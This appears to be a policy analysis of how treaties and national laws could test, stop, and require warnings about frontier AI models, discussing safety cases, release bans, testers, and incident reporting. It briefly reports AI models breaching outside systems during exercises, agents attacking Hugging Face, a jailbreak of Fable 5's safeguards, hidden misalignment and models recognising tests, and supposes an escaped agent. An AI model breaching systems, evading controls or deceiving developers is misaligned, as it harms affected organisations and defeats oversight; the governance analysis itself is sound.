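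Anthropic tried something similar with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which argued that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR. Its August 2026 report goes further and divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models.

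None of these four lines of evidence is conclusive, and Anthropic says two of them make hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion, provided they would not all fail for the same reason. Suppose two lines of evidence each have a one in five chance of being misleading. The chance that both are misleading is one in 25 if they are independent, but it remains one in five if a single problem, such as models recognising tests, would make both misleading.

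The strength of a safety case depends on the quality of its evidence and its reviewers. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Evidence that emerged after the model's release helped persuade it, including the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

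METR found another possible error in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. With a pass mark, such a mistake could decide whether a model may go on sale, while in a safety case it would weaken one part of a longer argument. However, governments would find pass marks easier to apply consistently. Two countries could read the same safety case and reach opposite conclusions, especially if the developer was based in one of them.

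### A treaty clause that bars release

A treaty could forbid the release of any model that fails its tests, but the drafters would have to say whether the tests must show that a model lacks dangerous abilities or only that adequate safeguards keep users from reaching them. The first requirement would have kept GPT-6.2 Astra off the market, while the second is much harder to test.

The drafters would also have to weigh two kinds of mistake. In a wrong pass, a dangerous model goes on sale. In a wrong failure, a harmless one stays off the market. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, W the cost of a wrong pass and F the cost of a wrong failure. Barring release has the lower expected cost when pW is greater than (1 − p)F, which is the same as

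p > F / (F + W)

If approving a dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as blocking a safe one, regulators should bar any model that has more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. If it would do nine times as much harm, they should tolerate a chance of up to 10%. Nobody can calculate these harms precisely, but the same reasoning shows why open-weight models need a stricter standard. A developer that discovers a danger in a closed model can limit the harm by restricting or withdrawing the model, but it can't recall published weights.

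Failing a model wrongly can also harm safety. OpenAI offers approved security specialists a version of GPT-6.2 with fewer restrictions on hacking, which they can use to find flaws before criminals do. A complete ban would take that tool away, while developers outside the treaty could go on selling similar models. A company might also keep using a failed model internally, where a clause about release would not apply. Drafters could reduce these harms by allowing vetted users limited access to models that fail.

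A company whose product is at stake will also challenge the test itself. OpenAI had no reason to dispute AISI's result, since it agreed with the rating. If a pass on Zero Energy had been a condition of release, OpenAI's lawyers could have pointed out that AISI's configuration error had given the model a head start. A treaty would therefore need rules for repeating a faulty test, and a deadline so that appeals can't be used to block a competitor.

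Some dangers have no accepted test to repeat. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis of OpenAI's proposals for American law, notes that experts have no agreed way to evaluate loss of control, AI that speeds up its own development, or a model's ability to help with hacking or weapons. For hacking, states could at least start from ranges like Zero Energy and update them often. For misalignment, any pass mark a treaty set now would be arbitrary, so it would make more sense to require a safety case and outside review until better tests exist.

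A pass should also expire, because the developer may train the model further and users may find better ways to draw out its abilities. METR (2026) says that, for misalignment, regularly assessing a whole company appears much more promising than assessing one model at its public release. Such assessments would include models that the company uses only internally and could detect problems that develop after a model has passed.

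## Who should run the tests, and who may stop a release?

The person or agency that tests a model doesn't have to be the one that decides what happens when the model does badly. Some testers can only advise the developer, while others can delay a release or help take a model off the market. Governments and companies proposed versions of each arrangement in 2025 and 2026, mostly in the United States. In June 2026, before Congress had adopted any of them, the American government used export control law to force a leading model offline.

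### Voluntary review

The lightest arrangement lets the developer refuse the test. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design such an arrangement. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, uses a classified benchmark to help decide whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer may then choose to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

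The 30 days were a compromise. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software company Black Duck, quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, thinks the president could not have gone beyond voluntary review without Congress, because existing national security laws offer no obvious basis for making a company submit a model.

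The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September, involves no government tester at all. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
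- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them independently
- a committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. A company that misses the deadline faces no penalty (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies may therefore hire auditors before agreeing on the standards the auditors should apply. The auditors will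 report to the company's own board, so the government may not hear of a bad result unless the company passes it on.

### The Fable 5 stop

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his government stopped a model that was already on sale. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected security specialists. On 12 June, an export control directive barred foreign nationals from using either version, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the directive gave no specific details of the danger.

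Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same code. The company still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed, according to Fortune (2026). The technical account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the danger was small.

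The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes this as the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict one of its models. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That sounds much like the clearance that was deliberately left out of the order.

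The episode suggests that developers may not be free to release what they like even in a country without a testing law. American officials had no clear power to demand a test, but they could still take a model offline. No AI statute specified what they had to prove or how long the stop could last. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Companies that dislike regulation may also prefer a written procedure to receiving a letter like this one.

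### A compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, also from June 2026, would make testing compulsory but leave the decision to release a model to its developer. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, it would evaluate the abilities and safeguards of the most capable models before their public release and recommend improvements. The developer could ignore the advice, but would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

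The test would also have a legal deadline. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that the rule would therefore bind developers only when CAISI had the capacity to test their models in time. Suppose five developers each release six models a year that need testing, and one team takes four weeks per model. A team can test 13 models a year, so CAISI would need three teams to test all 30, and more if several companies released models in the same month. With one team, 17 of the 30 could legally be released untested.

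The deadline protects developers from an agency that delays every decision. Lawmakers could keep that protection and close most of the gap by stopping the clock while a developer is slow to provide access, and by letting CAISI extend the deadline once if early results are worrying. The blueprint has one other incentive: it would bar federal agencies from using models that had missed a recognised safety evaluation. A company that released an untested model would lose those customers, though probably not many others.

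### Emergency stops

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill from July 2026, separates testing from the power to stop a model. Each of the largest developers would have to hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier could see unredacted records and question staff. At least every six months, it would have to send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not get it softened first. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would do about any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough.

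The verifier would have to decide whether the developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risks enough for its expected benefits to outweigh them. That is a hard question for a technical tester. An expert in hacking may be able to estimate how much a model helps an attacker, but has no special ability to weigh that harm against benefits such as faster medical research or cheaper software.

A verifier could not stop a model. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. The timetable for a stop would be:

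| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Provisional order, on a preliminary judgement | Lapses after 45 days at the latest |
| Developer's request for a hearing | Within 10 days of the order |
| Secretary's decision after the hearing | Within 30 days of the request |
| Final order, on a written finding | Lapses after 90 days |
| Renewal | Up to 90 days each time, on a new finding |

A developer that asked for a hearing on the tenth day might get a decision on the fortieth, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. Together the two orders could stop a model for 135 days before the Secretary had to justify the stop again. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds, so a company could lose up to 45 days of sales without an ordinary appeal. Anyone who broke an order would face a penalty of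 up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could lead to prison.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That clause might not have prevented the Fable 5 stop, even though it seems to address that case. If Anthropic's account is right, the reported technique fell far short of the bill's definition of catastrophe. Officials could still have used export controls by citing another national security concern, and lawyers would then have argued about whether that was the real reason. Even under the bill's procedure, an 18-day stop like Fable 5's could have ended before any court examined it.

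A stop order would cover modified versions of a model and, unless the order exempted them, later models trained largely on the original's outputs. This would keep a developer from avoiding the order by distilling the model into a new one. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them, so it would not apply to an unconnected company abroad that had already copied the model's abilities.

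### Power to block or reverse a release

Anthropic (2026) set out a different design in its Advanced AI Framework that June. Developers would test their own models and publish risk reports. Within six months of the law taking effect, they would also have to engage an independent evaluator to criticise those reports in public. A government agency would then look for four failures: missing reports or evaluations, an unqualified or biased evaluator, an evaluator who lacked time or access, and a finding that the models posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

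Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduced the framework, compares it with aviation safety. The comparison fits the power to ground a product but not the agency's role, since aviation regulators certify that a new airliner is safe before it carries passengers. One of several limits Anthropic offers would prevent the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. It could stop a model only if the developer's report or the outside evaluator had already identified the danger, or if the developer or evaluator had not done the job properly. This would protect companies from an overreaching agency. But if a competent evaluator missed a danger through an honest mistake, the agency could not stop the model, even if its own experts had spotted the danger.

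Another option is to make the agency go to court for every remedy, with temporary measures allowed when a catastrophe is imminent. Anthropic seems to have taken a similar approach in a confidential bill that it circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported that evaluators would need no licence and that the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court. Safety advocates considered this weaker than the main bill before Congress. The difference matters most in the first days of an emergency, because under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could act first and the company would have to object afterwards. The leaked bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic later said that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

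The European Union's AI Act does not require developers to get the European Commission's approval before releasing a model, but the Commission can have a model withdrawn afterwards. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the source code. If the Commission finds a serious systemic risk, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict the model's sale or remove it from the European market. Withdrawal would not reach copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission had not used these powers against a frontier model by early December 2026, so nobody knows how fast it could act.

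### Testing as a condition of release

The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would require the Department of Energy to run a testing programme for advanced AI. No developer could release an advanced system without taking part, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Officials could demand the code, training data and weights. The programme would last seven years, and within its first year the department would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight.

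The bill requires developers only to take part in the tests and hand over what the department asks for, not to pass, although it looks like the strictest of the American proposals. A developer that cooperated fully could apparently release its model the day after receiving an alarming report. The bill also sets no deadline for the tests, so officials willing to do so could delay a release by asking for more material. A treaty that copied the bill would need to state what happens after a bad result.

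China comes closer to requiring a pass. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. To pass under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of sampled questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of sampled harmless ones. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also questioned the models directly.

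The Chinese system shows that a government can examine hundreds of AI services before they reach the public. But most of the risks on its list concern content, such as subversion, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. Checking whether a chatbot gives forbidden answers is much easier than finding out whether it can break into a network, so the system does not show that any government could test hundreds of models for catastrophic dangers.

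### Which rules begin before release?

The arrangements also differ in whether they cover a model that only the developer's own staff use.

| Arrangement | Who tests | Power over release | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | NSA and other agencies | None | Not covered |
| White House Accord | Auditor hired by the company | None | Controls apply during training |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | None | Outside the release test, but covered by periodic assessments |
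| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifier | Secretary of Commerce can suspend | Covered, including by stop orders |
| Anthropic's framework | Independent evaluator | Agency could block or restrict | Covered in risk reports |
| S. 2938 | Department of Energy | No release without taking part | Ban begins at release |
| EU AI Act | Developer, then the Commission if needed | Commission can restrict or withdraw | Disputed |
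| Chinese rules | Developer, then the regulator | No public launch without filing | Not covered |

The Hugging Face break-in shows why the last column matters. A test tied to public release would not have applied to the research model behind most of the break-in. A verifier already inside the company under the FRONTIER Act could have asked about the agents' message board weeks earlier. The Secretary could then have suspended the experiment if the risk had met the bill's high standard.

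OpenAI's periodic assessments would also cover important internal models, but nobody could order a stop based on them. S. 2938 is less clear than the table suggests, because its definition of a developer includes anyone who has taken steps to start a training run. The department could so ask for the weights of an unreleased model, but it could not stop the company from using that model.

### Government or private testers?

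A government tester can use information that private firms lack. Officials who know how a biological weapon works can judge whether a model's advice would help to make one, and intelligence agencies know about undisclosed software flaws. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI argues that the federal government should lead the testing because no single American state could fully match this expertise and access. The same argument applies to small countries under a treaty, since few of them could build a testing agency on their own.

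Khan replies that a tester needs more than secret information. The US government does not yet have the necessary model access, testing methods or specialist staff, and most of the specialists work for developers. OpenAI proposes faster hiring, better pay and temporary government posts for industry researchers. Khan worries that if an agency develops and revises its methods with the companies it tests, the company that knows most about the technology will have the most influence over the rules. Requiring the agency to consult the public and give reasons for each change would reduce that influence, but would also slow the agency down.

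Private testers can hire more freely, but somebody has to pay them. Under both the White House Accord and the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays its own examiner. Suppose five firms could do the work and each has an 80% chance of recognising that a certain model is dangerous. If a government picks the firm at random, the model has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer can sound out all five and hire the most lenient, and their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one would pass it is

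1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Developers who choose their own evaluators can pick lenient ones, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign good ones to developers at random, perhaps with payment from a common industry fund. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the idea. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported in 2013 that when auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks, they became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories reduced their pollution. Judging a safety case is much harder than measuring smoke, but evaluators have the same motive to please the client.

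The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on licences instead. A verifier could lose its licence if it was no longer independent of the industry, or if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But the bill would also shield licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by the models they assessed. Some protection is reasonable, because few firms would accept the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. However, this protection makes the threat of losing a licence more important, and a government with only two or three licensed firms might hesitate to revoke one.

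Governments also have interests of their own. The Center for AI Safety says officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations days after the June order. Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman to Trump's supporters. There is no public evidence that politics played a part in the Fable 5 directive, but the letter gave no specific reasons, so outsiders can't easily rule it out. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard and let developers challenge its decisions in court, safeguards that matter most when a politician can stop a release.

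Both kinds of tester also need access to secrets, which gives thieves another target. S. 2938 would let officials demand a model's weights, and the government's copy would need the same protection as the developer's. For most purposes, testers can work on the developer's machines, which avoids a second copy but lets the developer see which tests they run. Anthropic would require evaluators to meet security standards that match the access they receive. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to describe any important limits on their access, so the government would know what they had been unable to examine.

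Khan thinks that, with only about five frontier developers in the country, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than one run by a new private industry. The case for government is strongest for hacking and weapons, where officials know things that a private firm could not. It is weaker for judging whether a company's internal controls work, because that requires long visits and close knowledge of the company, and a randomly assigned private auditor could do it just as well. The final decision to stop a release should rest with officials because they, unlike a hired evaluator, can answer to a court and a legislature.

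### Could one country rely on another's tests?

If every country tested every model separately, developers would have to repeat the same work, and countries without a capable institute would have to trust the companies. Countries could instead agree to accept one another's results. Aviation authorities have done this for decades. When the country where an aircraft is made certifies the design, other countries usually accept most of that work.

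The Boeing 737 MAX showed how that trust can fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did. European regulators then did their own review and let it fly again in January 2021, two months after the US regulator did. Negotiators should expect similar breakdowns under an AI treaty. The treaty could let a state accept foreign results in ordinary cases but run its own test if it states a reason to doubt them.

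AI testers also have less in common than aviation regulators do. The NSA's benchmark is classified, so a foreign government could not repeat the test or learn exactly what it measured. China's pass marks mainly cover content, and a model that met them could still be very good at hacking. Mutual recognition would have to begin with a few dangers for which states could agree on methods and share results. Each state would also want some protection against rivals testing their own companies too leniently.

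National institutes have already run some tests together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It had ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1, covering its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts that were not in a text it was given. They found that small differences in how testers set up the same test could change the scores. In later exercises, institutes tested safeguards in ten languages and checked AI agents for problems such as fraud and leaking private data.

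These exercises were meant to improve methods, and no release depended on them. The American and British institutes came closer to a regulator's work in late 2024, when they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Anthropic says the US government and Britain's AISI also spent weeks helping to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. The US government still stopped the model three days after release, on the basis of a different report. OpenAI's blueprint suggests that the network could in time develop common methods and help governments judge whether agreed safeguards are working, but the network would need its members' consent before its results could bind anyone.

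States could create a single international tester, which would apply the same standard everywhere and let small countries share its expertise. But it would need access to the most valuable secrets of rival states' companies, and the United States and China would each fear that its staff included the other's spies. States would more easily accept an arrangement like the one used under the Chemical Weapons Convention. When inspectors bring back samples from a suspected chemical attack, the treaty's organisation sends them to at least two approved national laboratories, which must pass regular proficiency tests to stay on the list. Two AI institutes from different countries could likewise test the same model, with the developer's home institute handling anything too sensitive to share. The organisers could check the institutes' competence by giving them models with known weaknesses to find.

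Even if governments agreed on test results, each could still act alone, and one country's decision to stop a release can affect all the others. The American directive took Fable 5 away from customers worldwide, and no other government had a say. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 on 26 June, but only to certain American organisations. Its foreign partners in Project Glasswing, who were using such models to repair software, had to wait for further talks with Washington. A treaty that lets states stop a release should therefore also require them to tell other states why, and should let trusted defenders abroad keep their access unless the danger comes from that access itself.

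## When should a developer or a state have to warn others?

A duty to warn requires a developer or its government to tell others about a danger, so that they can protect themselves, ask questions or object. It does not require the developer to stop. International rules could require a warning when a model reaches a capability threshold, even if nothing has gone wrong, or after an incident such as a theft of model weights or a break-in by an AI agent. A capability warning helps only if it comes well before the model is dangerous, so the hard part is deciding where to set the threshold. An incident report has to arrive quickly, often before anyone knows the cause.

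### Why the reporting line lies below the danger line

The first people to discover a dangerous ability are usually the engineers who train and test the model. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how the news should get from them to the people in charge. The paper imagines that the US government has taken over the development of AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of mental work. Technical staff would have to report to the project's leaders on three occasions:

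- at regular intervals, such as every quarter
- whenever "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, has grown by a set factor
- whenever a model shows an ability on a list drawn up in advance

Developers already used the second trigger to decide when to run their own tests. OpenAI had set the factor at two, Anthropic at four and Google DeepMind at six. The third trigger covers abilities that appear unexpectedly, but only if the list is precise and somebody tests for everything on it. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, had no such trigger. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that companies had to share their training plans and red-teaming results, but not report that a model had gained a particular ability.

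The paper recommends "a significant buffer" between the abilities that staff must report and those that would halt the project. Without one, leaders would learn of a danger only when it had already arrived. The size of the buffer depends on how fast models improve and how slowly institutions react. Suppose an ability, measured on some scale, doubles every d months, and t months can pass between a model crossing the reporting line and a government being ready for the danger. If D is the dangerous level, the reporting line should be no higher than

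D ÷ 2^(t/d)

Suppose the ability doubles every four months. A model might cross the line just after a quarterly test and go unnoticed for three months. The developer takes another month to check and report the result, and governments take four more to improve their defences. The ability doubles twice in those eight months, so the line should be at a quarter of the dangerous level. Cutting the developer's month to three days would shorten the total delay by less than an eighth, so a strict deadline can't make up for a line that is too high.

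Under a treaty, the developer would report to its own government, which would pass the warning to the other members or to a treaty body. A two-week deadline would probably be fast enough for most capability warnings. The EU AI Act already gives developers two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model meets the compute threshold or they know it will.

Some discoveries need to be reported faster than that. For these, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In 1979, the last year for which a detailed public description exists, any official could write a CRITIC message, but only the National Security Agency could send it on. The agency's system delivered the message to every recipient at once, ahead of less urgent traffic. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time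 critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

A treaty would also have to specify what happens after a warning. It could require the developer to move the model to a higher security level and let outsiders test it, and require member states to meet within a month. Making a halt automatic would be unwise, because staff who knew a report would stop their project would have a strong reason not to write it.

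### Anthropic's warning of November 2026

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company meets it if it observes or expects a large enough acceleration. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

METR had published its own estimate five days earlier, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using Anthropic's internal data, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the speed-up.

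The two organisations therefore disagreed about how much progress had already occurred. If the threshold had counted only observed progress, that disagreement could have delayed the warning for months. Because the policy also counts expected progress, Anthropic could give the warning without resolving the disagreement. But if the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, as METR considered plausible, Anthropic could have warned others three or four months sooner.

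Forecasts are hard for outsiders to check, however, and a company may have its own reasons to make one early or late. Anthropic's statement appeared in an amended S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. News that a company's research is speeding up may please investors, but a company that expects a regulator to respond with new restrictions might prefer to wait. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring developers to report the measurements behind a forecast and by letting an outside body declare that a threshold has been met.

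An S-1 is also an odd place for a safety warning, because it is meant to inform investors about risks to their money. It need not contain what a foreign health ministry or a rival laboratory would want to know. California's SB 53 comes closer to requiring a capability warning. Large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. But the summaries are confidential, and no other government has a right to see them.

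The public also saw little of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Governments that received a similar warning under a treaty would also have to rely on someone else's judgement.

Faster progress would also make an existing buffer too small. In the earlier example, if the ability doubled every two months instead of every four, it would double four times in the same eight months, so the reporting line would have to fall from a quarter of the dangerous level to a sixteenth.

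### Incident rules in the United States and Europe

Many frontier AI rules require developers to report incidents, but CSIS found that the deadlines differ. New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours, while California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice allow more or less time depending on the incident's severity.

| Rule | What the developer must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
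| California SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; stolen weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that raises catastrophic risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| California SB 53, imminent danger to life | The same incidents | An authority such as the police | 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act | A list close to California's | The state | 72 hours |
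| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | The same | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A death | The same | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | The same | 15 days |

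The European list is broader mainly because it doesn't require a catastrophe. According to CSIS, all the current American state bills, including Illinois's SB 315, define catastrophic risk as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Unlike the California and New York laws, SB 315 requires outside evaluation. While working inside the company, these evaluators may also find incidents that the developer missed or kept quiet about.

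The rules also differ in when the deadline starts to run. In California it starts when the developer discovers the incident, in New York when the developer determines that one has occurred, and under the Code when the developer learns that its model was involved. A company that investigates slowly can therefore delay its report without breaking the rule. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter, because its 72-hour deadline could also start when the developer knew enough to reasonably believe an incident had happened. It would also have counted some near misses as incidents, such as a model acting on its own in a way that showed an increased risk of critical harm.

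### What would a deadline have changed in Australia?

In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Information Age reported that the prime minister called the breach's direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

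The breach happened in June and the government heard about it in September, so the delay was at least nine weeks. If a 72-hour rule had applied and the company had noticed the breach at once, Australia would have known by early July at the latest. Its officials could have closed the gap in the portal, checked whether other agencies had the same weakness and examined the server logs while they were fresh. An early report might also have helped people outside Australia. A regulator who knew that an OpenAI model had entered a government system in June would have had good reason to ask, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, how the company contained its tests.

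But none of the deadlines in the table would clearly have required that report. SB 53 was in force, but nobody died or was injured, and OpenAI would have had to report the breach only if the model had also deceived it in a way that raised catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act does not apply until January 2027. The Code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches fits best, although OpenAI could have argued that the breach was not serious, or that the AI Act's exemption for research and testing covered the exercise.

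Any report under the Code would have gone to EU authorities, and any report under SB 53 to California's. Neither requires a developer to tell the foreign government whose computers its model has entered. Data-breach laws often don't help, because they usually require the organisation that held the data to report the breach, and that organisation may not know about it. A treaty could fill this gap by requiring developers to report any unauthorised entry by their models into an outside system, regardless of the damage, and by requiring the developer's government to tell the victim's.

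### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about some AI incidents. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed an alert system for incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks. Both governments announced the alert channel at the end of President Xi's state visit to Washington, which began on 23 September.

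The official texts are short and nearly identical. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which announces a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has the same two elements but calls the technology AI throughout. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese list doesn't mention this. The difference is probably harmless as long as both sides mean the same technology, but it would matter if one government later claimed that an incident involving an ordinary chatbot fell outside a channel for "super intelligence".

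Neither text defines an incident. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel for "serious incidents" and said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By mid-November, the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes.

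The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November seems to have left these gaps open. Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent described an understanding on military decisions, but it concerns how armed forces use AI and would not specify when either side should send an alert. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

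A working channel for warnings could be valuable even between governments that distrust each other. Suppose an agent escapes from an American company's test and breaks into a Chinese electricity company. Chinese engineers would see an attack coming from the United States and might blame American intelligence. The American government could use the channel to promptly explain the accident and tell them how to recognise the agent and shut it out. Christopher LaRoche, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, warns that without shared criteria for alerts, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. A government could also pass off deliberate spying as an escaped agent, so the recipient would want technical evidence along with the explanation.

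Existing communication lines between the United States and China have not always worked. Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Lim and Kok also point out that private companies have no role in the proposed system. This is a serious omission, because OpenAI or Moonshot would probably learn of an incident before its government did. The system therefore also needs domestic laws that require companies to report incidents to their governments.

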